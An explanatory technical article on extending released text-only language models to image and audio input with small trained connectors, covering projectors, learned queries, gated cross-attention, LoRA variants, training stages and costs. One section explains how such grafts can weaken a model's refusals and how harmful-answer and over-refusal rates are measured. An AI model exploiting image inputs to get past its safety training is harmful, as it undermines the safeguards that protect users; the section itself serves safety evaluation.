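# Adding image and audio input to released language models with small trained adapters

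## What is joined to what: encoder, connector and language model

Many of the large language models released for download accept only text. Someone who wants a model that can answer questions about a photograph or a recording can train a new one on images, sound and text together, which is expensive, or extend an existing one. The extended system has three parts. An encoder, already trained for another purpose, turns the image or sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, usually small and newly trained, converts those vectors into ones that fit the language model. The language model, or backbone, then processes them along with the words of the user's question. The assembly is a graft, meaning a released language model joined to an encoder that had no part in its training.

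In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion. They trained only the connector, which has 50 million parameters, less than 0.01% of GLM-5.2's size.

### Tokens, vectors and the next word

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has a number that identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. After this step the model handles only vectors. Dozens of layers transform them in sequence, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the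 vector at the final position to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product, with each token conditional on all the tokens before it:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens which really came next get higher probabilities.

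The embedding table turns input tokens into vectors. The first layer multiplies any vector of the right length by its matrices, whether it is the table's row for "dog" or the output of another network. This makes it possible to connect an image or audio encoder to the language model, but whether the model then produces sensible output has to be tested.

### What an encoder puts out

The encoder in most early image grafts is CLIP or a relative of it. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for captions, trained together on pairs of images and captions. Training pulls the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) puts the amount of training data for this type of encoder at millions or even billions of noisy pairs from the web. A graft keeps only the image network.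 It uses the grid of vectors that the network computes for the separate parts of the picture, rather than a single summary vector for the whole image.

Speech encoders also output vectors. The encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, produces one for each short slice of time, as CLIP does for each patch of an image.

### One photograph, one question

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it has few parts. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a CLIP encoder, a small two-layer network as connector, and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama 2 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The example photograph comes from the demonstration of the first LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle in city traffic. The question is "What is unusual about this image?"

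1. Software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into squares of 14 by 14. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each holding 588 numbers (196 pixels with three colour values apiece).
2. The encoder turns every patch into a vector, and its layers pass information between patches, so the vector for the iron also reflects the car behind it. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers.
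3. The connector converts each of the 576 vectors, one at a time, from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the width of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. (*X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out these shapes.) The results are the image tokens.
4. The tokenizer cuts the question into, say, eight tokens, and the embedding table supplies eight more vectors of 5,120 numbers. The program joins everything into one sequence of 584 vectors. The photograph accounts for nearly 99% of it.
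5. Vicuna processes the sequence and computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The program picks one, adds its embedding to the end, and repeats until the model produces the marker for the end of a turn.

The language model outputs ordinary text and never has to predict an image token. A connector of this kind, one linear layer or a small multilayer perceptron, is called a projector. The first LLaVA used a single matrix W to turn the encoder's output Z into image tokens H = W · Z. For the widths above, W has about 5.2 million weights.

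When asked what was unusual about a photograph, the first LLaVA answered that a man was ironing clothes on the back of a minivan or van. When asked in a new conversation what was happening in the scene, it said he was on top of a yellow SUV, holding a portable ladder. Both answers are fluent, but they don't match. The fluency comes from the language model, so it is poor evidence of how much information from the photograph reached it.

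### Why the backbone can use vectors that no word produced

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists the main hypotheses about why such a small connector is enough. Large language models may be general-purpose processors that need little adaptation to a new kind of input. They may learn a good deal about what the world looks like from text alone. Or networks trained separately on images and on text may end up with similarly arranged representations, so that the connector has little to do beyond aligning them.

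Their own experiments offer limited evidence on the last idea. They paired three encoders with three frozen language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained only the connector, on image captions. An automated judge scored the captions the combined models produced from 1 to 10. Models with CLIP or SigLIP, encoders whose training included text, averaged 6.8, while those with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, averaged 4.4. For comparison, Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished vision-language model, scored 8.5. So an encoder trained with text makes the connector much more effective, but the connector can convey some image content even when the encoder was trained only on images.

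In the GLM-5.2 graft, image tokens bear little resemblance to text tokens when they enter the backbone, but become more similar to them in later layers. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token, where 0 means the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 means they point the same way. The similarity was only 0.02 when the tokens entered the backbone. It had risen to 0.46 at layer 12 and reached 0.91 near the end of the network, at layer 77. The separation at the input is an example of the modality gap, the distance between the region of the backbone's vector space where image or audio tokens lie and the region where text tokens lie.

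Krojer and colleagues looked for the text vectors nearest to each image token and had GPT-5 judge whether these described the matching part of the picture. Across 15 models and all layers, the descriptions fit for 32% of image tokens when the vectors came from the embedding table, 24% when they came from the model's output vocabulary, and 68% when they were the vectors that words have inside the model, in the context of a sentence. Image tokens at the input and in the early layers looked most like text from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. The connector seems to skip the stage of spelling and word identity and deliver something closer to meaning. The percentages depend on the GPT-5 judge, whose agreement with human annotators was substantial but not perfect (Cohen's kappa 0.68 on 1,020 cases).

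Language models arrange their embeddings differently, so a connector is specific to the backbone it was trained for. Lee and colleagues tried to transfer a Kimi model's connector to Qwen3 models by fitting the best linear map, plus a constant shift, between the embeddings of the tokens the models share. The remaining error was 77 to 89% of the squared length of the target embeddings. They used the result as a starting point for further training.

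### Frozen weights and LoRA

A part of a network is frozen if training leaves its weights unchanged, but it is still used during training. To train a connector in front of a frozen backbone, the program runs the combined model on an image, a question and a known answer, and measures how improbable the backbone made that answer. It then works backwards through the backbone's layers to find how changing the connector would make the answer more probable, and updates only the connector.

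If the language model stays frozen and the image enters only as extra vectors in the sequence, a text-only prompt passes through exactly the same weights as before. The combined model therefore answers it as the original model did, and refuses the same requests.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lies between freezing and full training. For a weight matrix W, it leaves the stored numbers alone and trains two thin matrices B and A whose product it adds:

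W′ = W + B · A

If W is 5,120 by 5,120, it has 26.2 million entries. At a rank of 16, B is 5,120 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,120, so together they have about 164,000 entries, or 0.6% as many as W. This saves a great deal of memory during training, and subtracting B · A recovers the original model.

The word "frozen" can mislead when a language model has LoRA adapters. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), which continues the training of LLaVA-1.5, describes the language model as frozen and also as carrying LoRA adapters. Vicuna's stored weights W are indeed frozen, but the model computes its answers with W′, which differs from W for every prompt, with or without an image. A LoRA-trained backbone therefore counts as changed for any question about what a graft has lost.

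### From Frozen to LLaVA

The early systems differ mainly in which parts were frozen during training. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli et al., 2021) kept the language model fixed and trained the image encoder itself to output vectors that the model could take as a prefix to the text. The system, called Frozen, had about 7 billion parameters and scored 29.6% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, without training on that task.

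*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) froze both the encoder and the language model and added new layers between the language model's existing ones that let text positions attend to the image. Each new layer has a gate that starts at zero, so at the first training step the combined model behaves exactly like the original language model. But the trained part was large, accounting for 10.2 billion of the 80 billion parameters in the largest Flamingo.

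*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) returned to feeding vectors into the language model's input. Li and colleagues trained a module of 188 million parameters, the Q-Former, to reduce an image to 32 vectors, which they called "soft visual prompts". BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2 against 56.3% for the largest Flamingo, with 54 times fewer trained parameters.

In the same year, LLaVA replaced the Q-Former with the single matrix described above. Liu and colleagues first trained the matrix alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained it together with all of Vicuna, the language model, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images, so the language model was no longer frozen.

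### Grafts and natively multimodal models

The alternative to grafting is to train one model on several kinds of input from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls this native multimodal pre-training, in which a single network learns from documents that mix images and text and maps image patches directly to vectors in the same sequence as the words. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, without a pretrained encoder. They describe the dominant approach as still being to connect a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model with a projection layer, then continue training on multimodal data.

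That last step, continued training, produces the mixed cases, and the literature does not agree on what to call them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "late fusion" for encoders attached to a finished language model and counts Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 as native models of a "mid-fusion" type. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL among systems assembled from separate parts and Kimi K2.5 under early fusion, where vision is present from the start of training. A model's history is therefore more useful than its label. The relevant facts are whether the backbone was first a finished text-only model, whether anyone trained its weights after attaching the encoder and on how much data, and whether the developer's safety training came before or after the images.

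When a developer adds an encoder to its own text model and then trains everything further at length, the original language model has changed substantially by release, and the developer has had the chance to include images in safety training. Results on such a model therefore apply only loosely to a released model that has been given an encoder with little training. The further training also changes which parts are worth reusing. In experiments that started from a pretrained language model and then trained on images, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that a ready-made CLIP-type encoder did worse than one trained from scratch alongside the language model, mostly on reading text, charts and visual detail. The paper hypothesizes that this is because the new encoder adapts to the language model from its first update. A developer with a small training budget can't train an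 encoder from scratch and has to use a ready-made one as it is.

### How a chat model learns to refuse, and how people count refusals

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. To change that, developers collect requests the model should refuse, pair them with written refusals, and train the model to give those refusals high probability. Often they add a second round in which people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely. They also include harmless requests, some deliberately worded to sound alarming ("how do I kill a Python process?"), because a model trained only on refusals starts refusing everything.

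For a text-only model, all of those examples entered through the embedding table, so the safety training shaped how the network handles sequences of word vectors, with no image or audio tokens among them. A graft can therefore weaken refusals in two ways. The new training may change the weights that produce refusals, which also affects plain text prompts. Or those weights may be intact, but the image or audio tokens put the backbone in a state that the safety training never covered. If the backbone is fully frozen, only the second is possible.

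Two measurements recur in the tests. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a person, a classifier or another language model. Papers also call it attack success rate, unsafe rate or jailbreak success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful-answer rate of zero.

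Some studies count refusals instead, often by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This is cheap, but it measures something else. Suppose a graft gets 100 harmful requests, each with an image, and 60 of the replies contain a refusal phrase. In five of those 60 the model apologises and then gives the harmful content anyway. Of the other 40 replies, 20 misread the image and wander off the subject, eight offer safety advice, and 12 are really harmful. A refusal count would suggest that the model failed 40 times out of 100. A classifier that looks for harmful content, if it makes no mistakes, finds 17 cases. (The numbers are invented, but each kind of reply is common enough.)

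The 20 misread images are a particular problem with grafts. A graft with a poor connector gives few harmful answers to requests that depend on a picture, because the connector doesn't pass the picture's content to the language model. Improving the connector may then raise the harmful-answer rate even if the backbone's refusals don't change. A low rate is hard to interpret without a test of ordinary image understanding on the same model.

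## Choosing the connector

LLaVA's projector keeps a vector for every patch of the image and adds nothing to the language model. Other connectors compress the image into fewer tokens or add trained parts inside the language model. The choice affects the number of weights to train, how much of the input each image takes up, and whether the language model still processes plain text exactly as before. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that most recent models use a simple projection and lists pooling, attention-based compression and cross-attention inside the language model as alternatives.

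The parameter counts below assume the CLIP encoder from the ironing example (ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels), which produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. They also assume a backbone with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, like the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. All counts except the Q-Former's come from multiplying the matrix dimensions and omit small terms such as biases.

### Projectors and patch merging

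For this pairing, the matrix W of a linear projector (H = W · Z) is 4,096 by 1,024 and has 4.2 million weights. The projector acts on each patch separately, so it moves no information between patches. Information about objects' relative positions must already be in the encoder's vectors, or the backbone must recover it from the order of the tokens.

Liu and colleagues chose a linear projector for the first LLaVA because it was light, which let them experiment with training data quickly. They said gated cross-attention and the Q-Former might be more effective but left them for future work, so LLaVA's success doesn't show that a projector works better than either.

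LLaVA-1.5 replaced the single matrix with a two-layer perceptron:

H = W₂ · g(W₁ · Z)

Here g is a fixed function, GELU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without g, W₂ and W₁ would combine into a single matrix, and the connector couldn't treat vectors from different parts of the encoder's space differently. W₁ has 4.2 million weights and W₂, at 4,096 by 4,096, has 16.8 million, for a total of 21 million, or 0.3% of the backbone.

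Both versions produce 576 tokens. To get fewer, a developer can merge neighbouring patches first. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes the result through a two-layer perceptron. The joining step, known as pixel-unshuffle, loses no information by itself. For CLIP's output, it rearranges the same 589,824 numbers from 576 vectors of 1,024 into 144 vectors of 4,096. The perceptron's first matrix grows to 4,096 by 4,096, so the connector has 34 million weights. Merging three-by-three blocks of patches gives 64 tokens but lengthens the joined vectors to 9,216 numbers. The perceptron has to reduce each of these to 4,096, which brings the connector to about 55 million weights.

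### Learned queries: the Q-Former and the Perceiver resampler

The other way to shorten the sequence starts from a fixed set of trained vectors, the queries. Each query produces one image token. For a query q and patch vectors z₁ to z₅₇₆, an attention layer computes

output = Σᵢ aᵢ · (W_V · zᵢ), with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · (W_K · zᵢ) / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors compared and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The output is a weighted average over the whole image, and training determines which kinds of patches each query weights heavily. The number of outputs equals the number of queries, however large the picture.

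BLIP-2's Q-Former has nine times as many parameters as the two-layer perceptron. It is a small transformer whose 32 queries attend to one another as well as to the image patches. Its developers first trained it on images and captions without the language model, then added a linear layer to match that model's width.

The Perceiver resampler does much the same without a text branch. Its queries, usually called latents, attend to the patches and are updated in each of a stack of attention layers. Flamingo and Idefics2, an open model from 2024, both use this design, and Flamingo's resampler outputs 64 vectors. Six layers of width 1,024, with the usual feed-forward network in each, would have about 75 million weights, and the final projection to the backbone's width adds four million.

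Both designs use the same queries for every image and, in their basic form, for every question. If a user asks about the number on a distant licence plate, the connector compresses the image without using the question. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, feeds the instruction into the Q-Former for this reason.

Like a projector, learned queries only add vectors to the input, so with a frozen backbone they leave plain-text prompts unaffected.

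### Gated cross-attention

Flamingo's connector adds no image tokens to the sequence. In the layers it inserts into the backbone, each text position attends to the image vectors that the resampler supplies. If x is the vector at a text position and v stands for the image vectors, a new layer computes

y = x + tanh(α) · A(x, v)

where A is the cross-attention and α is a single trained number, the gate. Training starts with α = 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the layer returns y = x for every image and whatever random weights A contains. Every original layer therefore receives exactly the input it would have had without the insertion.

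The gate can still be trained, because the derivative of y with respect to α is (1 − tanh²(α)) · A(x, v), which equals A(x, v) at α = 0 and is generally not zero. The derivative with respect to the weights inside A has the factor tanh(α), so those weights stay fixed at the first step and begin to change only once α is nonzero. The image therefore influences the computation gradually, and random weights never disturb the backbone at full strength.

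After training, the gates are open, so their initial values no longer guarantee that the language model processes plain text as it originally did. Each of Flamingo's new layers also contains a feed-forward network with its own gate, and that network acts on text vectors even when there is no image. To run the original computation on a text-only prompt, the software must skip the added layers.

The new layers are large because they work at the backbone's full width. In each new layer, cross-attention uses two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and two 4,096 by 1,024 matrices, or 42 million weights. A feed-forward network with the usual fourfold expansion adds 134 million. Inserting a new layer after every fourth backbone layer adds eight layers with 1.4 billion weights in total, 67 times as many as the two-layer perceptron has.

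### LLaMA-Adapter

LLaMA-Adapter, a 2023 method for Meta's Llama models, applies the zero gate on a much smaller scale. *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining prompt embeddings with modified attention. In each of the upper layers, every position can attend to a few trained prompt vectors as well as the text. The layer computes attention over these vectors separately, multiplies the result by a gate that starts at zero, and adds it to the ordinary attention output.

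With ten prompt vectors in each of 30 layers, the method trains 10 × 30 × 4,096 = 1.2 million numbers. For image input, a projection of around four million weights converts a summary of the picture to the backbone's width and adds it to the prompt vectors. Training takes little compute. Abdulla and colleagues cite a run that tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in under an hour on eight A100 processors, where full training had needed several GPU-days, though that comparison is for instruction following, not image input. The backbone receives only a summary of the picture, which suits questions like "what is this?" better than reading a table. The trained prompt vectors are also present when the user sends only text, so once the gates have opened, they change plain-text answers too, unless someone switches the adapter off.

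### LoRA that plain text does not pass through

A projector sometimes isn't enough, and the backbone's own weights have to adapt before the model handles images well. Ordinary LoRA, with its added matrices B · A, changes the computation for every prompt. Two variants confine the change. For the vector xᵢ at position i, all three can be written in one form:

output at position i = W · xᵢ + mᵢ · B · A · xᵢ

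In ordinary LoRA, mᵢ is always 1. In a LoRA that depends on the input type, mᵢ is 1 at every position if the prompt contains an image and 0 at every position if it doesn't. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal (2025) works this way. It adds one set of LoRA matrices for images and another for speech to a frozen text model, and the software activates them according to the user's input. A text-only prompt uses the original weights, but if the prompt includes an image, the text also goes through the altered weights.

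The narrower variant sets mᵢ to 1 only at image-token positions. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) call it Image-LoRA in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*. Text positions go through W alone even when an image is present, but they still attend to image positions whose vectors have changed.

Luo and colleagues narrow the intervention further by changing only the value matrices. In an attention layer, a text position compares its query with the keys of the image positions to weight them, then takes the weighted sum of their values. Changing an image position's key alters where the text attends, and changing its value alters what the text receives from there. Changing its query doesn't affect any text position in that layer. Value-only updates did best overall in their experiments. Updating all four attention matrices helped only when there were fewer image tokens, and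 it required many more parameters.

They also train only some of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. To choose the heads, they attach a rank-1 LoRA to every head, run one forward and one backward pass on each example in a small probe set, and rank the heads by the squared size of the gradient. A large gradient means adjusting that head would lower the error quickly. The selection also favours heads that differ from one another.

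Rank-16 LoRA on all four attention matrices of the example backbone trains 16.8 million weights. Image-LoRA at the same rank shares the matrix A across a layer, so it would train 2.6 million with eight of the 32 heads chosen in each layer.

Image-LoRA matched or came close to standard LoRA on tasks that require locating things in an image. It did better than standard LoRA on ViLP, a benchmark designed to detect models that answer from the question's wording and ignore the image. All of these tests started from models that already accepted images, mainly Qwen2.5-VL. Image-LoRA therefore preserved the text behaviour of the finished vision-language model, whose developers had already trained its backbone on images. The same formula would preserve the original text model if someone used it to add image input to a text-only model, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this, and the text-only model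 would still need a projector.

### What 576 tokens cost

Vicuna's current version has a context window of 4,096 tokens. One image at 576 tokens uses 14% of it, and seven images use 4,032 tokens, leaving 64 for the question and answer. A single document page can use as many tokens as seven images if the software cuts it into six slices, adds a thumbnail of the whole page and encodes each view at full resolution.

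Memory grows in step. For every token, the model stores a key and a value in each of its 32 layers, which at two bytes per number comes to 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes. An image of 576 tokens therefore occupies about 300 megabytes for as long as the conversation lasts. Reading it takes roughly eight trillion arithmetic operations, at two per weight and token. With 64 tokens the image takes 1.6% of the window, 34 megabytes and 0.9 trillion operations. (Many newer models have longer windows and share keys and values between heads, so the absolute figures are smaller for them, but the ratio of nine to one stays.)

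The saving applies only to the language model, because the encoder has already processed all 576 patches before the connector compresses anything. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) puts a merging step inside the encoder, after its sixth layer, initialised with weights copied from that layer. This cut the encoder's computation by 56% and kept average accuracy within 0.8 points of a version that merged after the encoder. When the step was placed after the third layer instead, the average fell from about 70 to below 40. The method requires retraining the encoder, so it is of little use to anyone who must use the encoder unchanged.

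The loss from compression is clearest in text and fine detail. Fang and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with fourfold and sixteenfold compression; the ninefold reduction from 576 tokens to 64 lies between the two. With eight million training examples and images cut into slices, the heavier compression lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 73.3 to 70.6. The score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, fell from 83.6 to 79.1, while the score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell only from 60.3 to 58.6. A model adapted for photographs can probably work with 64 tokens, but the loss is harder to accept for receipts and charts.

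### Controlled comparisons

Published models differ in encoder, language model and training data, so their scores are weak evidence about connectors. Two studies from 2026 held most of these factors constant.

Fang and colleagues compared a query-based resampler with patch merging plus a perceptron. Both used the same encoder (SigLIP 2), language model (Qwen3), training recipe and number of tokens. The perceptron won in all five settings:

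| Compression | Training examples | Resampler | Merging and perceptron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 4 million | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| 4× | 8 million | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| 16× | 4 million | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| 16× | 8 million | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 16× | 16 million | 70.4 | 70.8 |

Fang and colleagues attribute the result to layout. Merged patches stay in grid order, whereas the resampler's queries attend to the whole image and have to learn from data where things are. Parameter count doesn't explain the result, since the resampler had more parameters at fourfold compression, where it lost by the widest margin.

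With eight million examples, the resampler scored almost three points lower at fourfold compression than at sixteenfold, although it had four times as many tokens. More tokens can't in principle convey less, so the larger set of queries was probably harder to train. That also fits the gap of only 0.4 points in the setting with the most data.

In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to adding image input on a low budget. They froze both the encoder (DINOv2) and the 7-billion-parameter language model (Vicuna), and trained six types of connector on image captions alone. The dimensions are the same as in the worked example. CIDEr measures how much a generated caption overlaps with human-written captions, with more weight on distinctive phrases. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so guessing scores about 50%.

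| Connector | Image tokens | CIDEr | Captions naming an absent object | POPE accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear projector | 576 | 0.29 | 21.6% | 61.7% |
| Two-layer perceptron | 576 | 0.47 | 11.3% | 66.8% |
| 2 × 2 merging and perceptron | 144 | 0.51 | 13.8% | 57.2% |
| Convolutional layers and pooling | 144 | 0.23 | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 32 learned queries | 32 | 0.26 | 33.7% | 59.3% |
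| 64 learned queries | 64 | 0.19 | 31.6% | 62.0% |

The perceptron's advantage over the linear layer is large, and a second experiment supports it. When Shen and colleagues replaced the nonlinear mapping in their connector with a linear one, CIDEr dropped from 0.50 to 0.32. Learned queries did badly on captions, and 64 queries did worse than 32, as in Fang and colleagues' results.

The scores in the POPE column are less reliable. The scoring program counts an answer as "no" only if its first sentence contains an explicit negation. A model trained only on captions may describe the scene instead of answering the question, which the program records as a "yes". Some of the differences may therefore reflect the form of the answers more than what the model recognized in the image. The convolutional connector ranked first of the six on POPE but fifth on captions, so ranking connectors by a single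 benchmark is risky.

Shen and colleagues used all six as baselines for their own new connector, which scored 0.56 on CIDEr and 82.9% on POPE. Based on the layer widths in the paper, the parts it needs to answer a question have over 200 million weights, about ten times as many as the two-layer perceptron, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its design from that of its size. Neither study reproduces BLIP-2's separate training of the Q-Former on images and text. Together they are evidence against training learned queries from scratch on little data, but weaker evidence about reusing an already trained Q-Former.

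### Does the design matter more than the rest?

Fang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of how much each choice affects the average score on the same eight benchmarks. The type of connector changed the average by 0.4 to 6.9 points. Going from fourfold to sixteenfold compression lowered it by 2.4 to 3.2 points. Cutting images into slices instead of encoding them whole raised it by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and raised scores on reading text by 3.6 to 5.5. Replacing SigLIP 2 with another strong encoder, MoonViT, raised the average by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Encoders of different kinds differ more, as the caption scores for CLIP and DINOv2 in the *LatentLens* experiments showed.

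The language model can matter more than any of these. Lee and colleagues varied the size of the Qwen3 backbone while keeping the encoder, projector design and training recipe fixed. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, then levelled off at 43.4% with 32 billion. The GLM-5.2 graft, trained with a somewhat different setup, reached 56.8%, but GLM-5.2 still got 42.3% without the images, so part of such a score has nothing to do with vision. On the original MMMU, it scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, while BLIP-2 scored 34.0% with them. Differences in MMMU scores between grafts are therefore largely due to their language models.

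Lee and colleagues' results indicate that the GLM-5.2 projector was limited by its training data, not by its small capacity, which earlier researchers had blamed for the weakness of frozen grafts. They trained the finished projector further on 1,000 examples of a single task, with everything else frozen. With the same 50 million weights, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two photographs, and from 53.8% to 76.9% at matching artistic styles. Counting improved only from 40.0% to 45.8%, and each result comes from a single run.

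The connector's design matters a good deal when training data is scarce, mainly because learned queries then work poorly and a linear layer loses accuracy while saving very little. With more data, a perceptron and a resampler perform almost equally well, and the encoder, the resolution and the number of tokens deserve more attention than the connector. For a first attempt with a frozen backbone, a two-layer perceptron is the sensible default, with patch merging if 576 tokens are too many.

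The table gives sizes for the example pairing. The entries on plain text assume that the backbone's original weights stay frozen.

| Design | Trained parameters | Tokens added per image | Plain-text computation identical? | Suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear projector | 4.2 million | 576 | Yes | Quick check that an encoder and a backbone can work together |
| Two-layer perceptron | 21 million | 576 | Yes | Default for single images |
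| 2 × 2 merging and perceptron | 34 million | 144 | Yes | Several images, or documents in slices |
| 3 × 3 merging and perceptron | 55 million | 64 | Yes | Many photographs, little fine text |
| Q-Former | 188 million (BLIP-2) | 32 | Yes | Reusing one that is already trained |
| Perceiver resampler | about 80 million (six layers) | 64 | Yes | Many images or video frames, with millions of training examples |
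| Gated cross-attention | about 1.4 billion (eight layers), plus any resampler | 0 | Only if the software skips the new layers | Large training budgets and long series of images |
| LLaMA-Adapter | about 5 million | 0 | No, unless switched off | Very cheap tuning where a coarse view of the image is enough |
| LoRA switched on by input type | 17 million at rank 16, plus a projector | As for the projector | Yes | Backbones that need to adapt to images while text-only use stays fixed |
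| Image-LoRA | about 3 million at rank 16, plus a projector | As for the projector | Yes | The same, with text positions kept on the original weights; untested on fresh grafts |

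## Training an image graft: stages, data and cost

A new projector starts with random weights, so the backbone can't use its output at first. The usual training procedure dates from the first LLaVA and has two stages, with captions used in the first and conversations in the second.

### Captions first, then conversations

The caption stage trains only the projector. For this stage, Liu and colleagues selected a varied set of 595,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a web collection of about three million. They listed the noun phrases in all the captions and dropped those that occurred fewer than three times. They then went through the remaining phrases from rarest to most common, adding every caption that contained each phrase, or a random 100 if there were more. Each pair became a short conversation, with a request such as "Describe the image concisely" and the caption as the reply.

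The conversation stage trains the projector and all of Vicuna together, while the encoder stays frozen. The data are 58,000 conversations about photographs, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. GPT-4 wrote them from existing captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, because the version that Liu and colleagues used could not take images as input. Any wrong guess it made about a scene therefore went into the training data as a correct answer.

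Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out each stage. Training directly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 90.9% when the caption stage came first. Leaving out the conversation stage lowered performance far more. GPT-4 graded LLaVA's answers to 90 questions about 30 photographs against those of a text-only GPT-4 that had descriptions of the pictures. LLaVA's score was 85.1% of the text-only GPT-4's with the conversation stage and 21.5% without it. Because GPT-4 also wrote the training data, some of that gain may be style, but a 64-point difference is too large for style alone to explain.

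### The loss and the tokens it counts

Both stages minimise the same quantity, the average negative log-probability of the correct answer tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image tokens, all text before xᵢ)

The sum runs over the N tokens of the assistant's replies, including the marker that ends each reply. The question and image tokens affect the predictions but add no terms to the sum.

Suppose the reply for the ironing photograph has 20 tokens, including the end marker. The sequence then has 604 vectors, and the loss is an average over the last 20. If the model gives the token "ironing" a probability of 0.01, that token's term in the average is 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the term falls to 0.7.

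This average favours long replies. If a batch contains a one-word answer of two tokens, including its end marker, and a 300-token description, the answer supplies only 0.7% of the terms. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) found that Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did worse than expected on yes-or-no and one-word questions for this reason. Giving short replies more weight in the loss solved the problem. They also found that when only the encoder side is trained, the model follows instructions poorly unless the loss covers some of the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat.

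Implementations differ in how image tokens attend to one another. Li (2023), in *Large Multimodal Models*, describes a scheme in which every image token can attend to every other, while a text token attends to the whole image and the text before it. The alternative is to let each image token attend only to earlier tokens, as the backbone does with words. Lee and colleagues tried both schemes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, with the image either at the start of the sequence or inside the user's message. The four versions scored between 32.5% and 33.6% on MMMU-Pro, so the backbone's ordinary attention is good enough.

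### What the early grafts cost

The 2023 systems show how little computation a basic graft needs, though their training times are now dated. LLaVA's caption stage took under four hours on eight A100 processors, and its conversation stage took under ten.

LLaVA-1.5 took about twice as long to train, mainly because of its higher image resolution. It used 558,000 captions and 665,000 conversation examples, which included established question sets with short answers. The added questions made the largest difference on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. The score rose from 810 to 1,197 with one such question set, and to 1,324 once the prompts stated the expected answer format. Replacing the linear projector with a perceptron added only 31 points. Randomly removing up to 75% of the training mixture did not significantly lower performance.

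In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the backbone, Vicuna, frozen throughout. They reused BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former and trained a single linear layer on about five million image-caption pairs. The resulting model often repeated itself or broke off mid-sentence, so they had it describe 5,000 images, used ChatGPT to clean up the descriptions, checked them by hand and kept about 3,500. Seven minutes of training on these made the model's language noticeably more natural. People judged its answers to 100 requests, such as writing a recipe or a poem from a picture, and accepted 65, compared with 5 for BLIP-2. That test mostly measures fluent writing, which the frozen Vicuna could already produce. Lee and colleagues report that MiniGPT-4 scored only 27.6% on MMMU.

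The same two stages also work with larger backbones. *Mini-Gemini* (2024) reports training a version with 34 billion parameters within two days on four machines, or 32 processors at the standard eight per machine.

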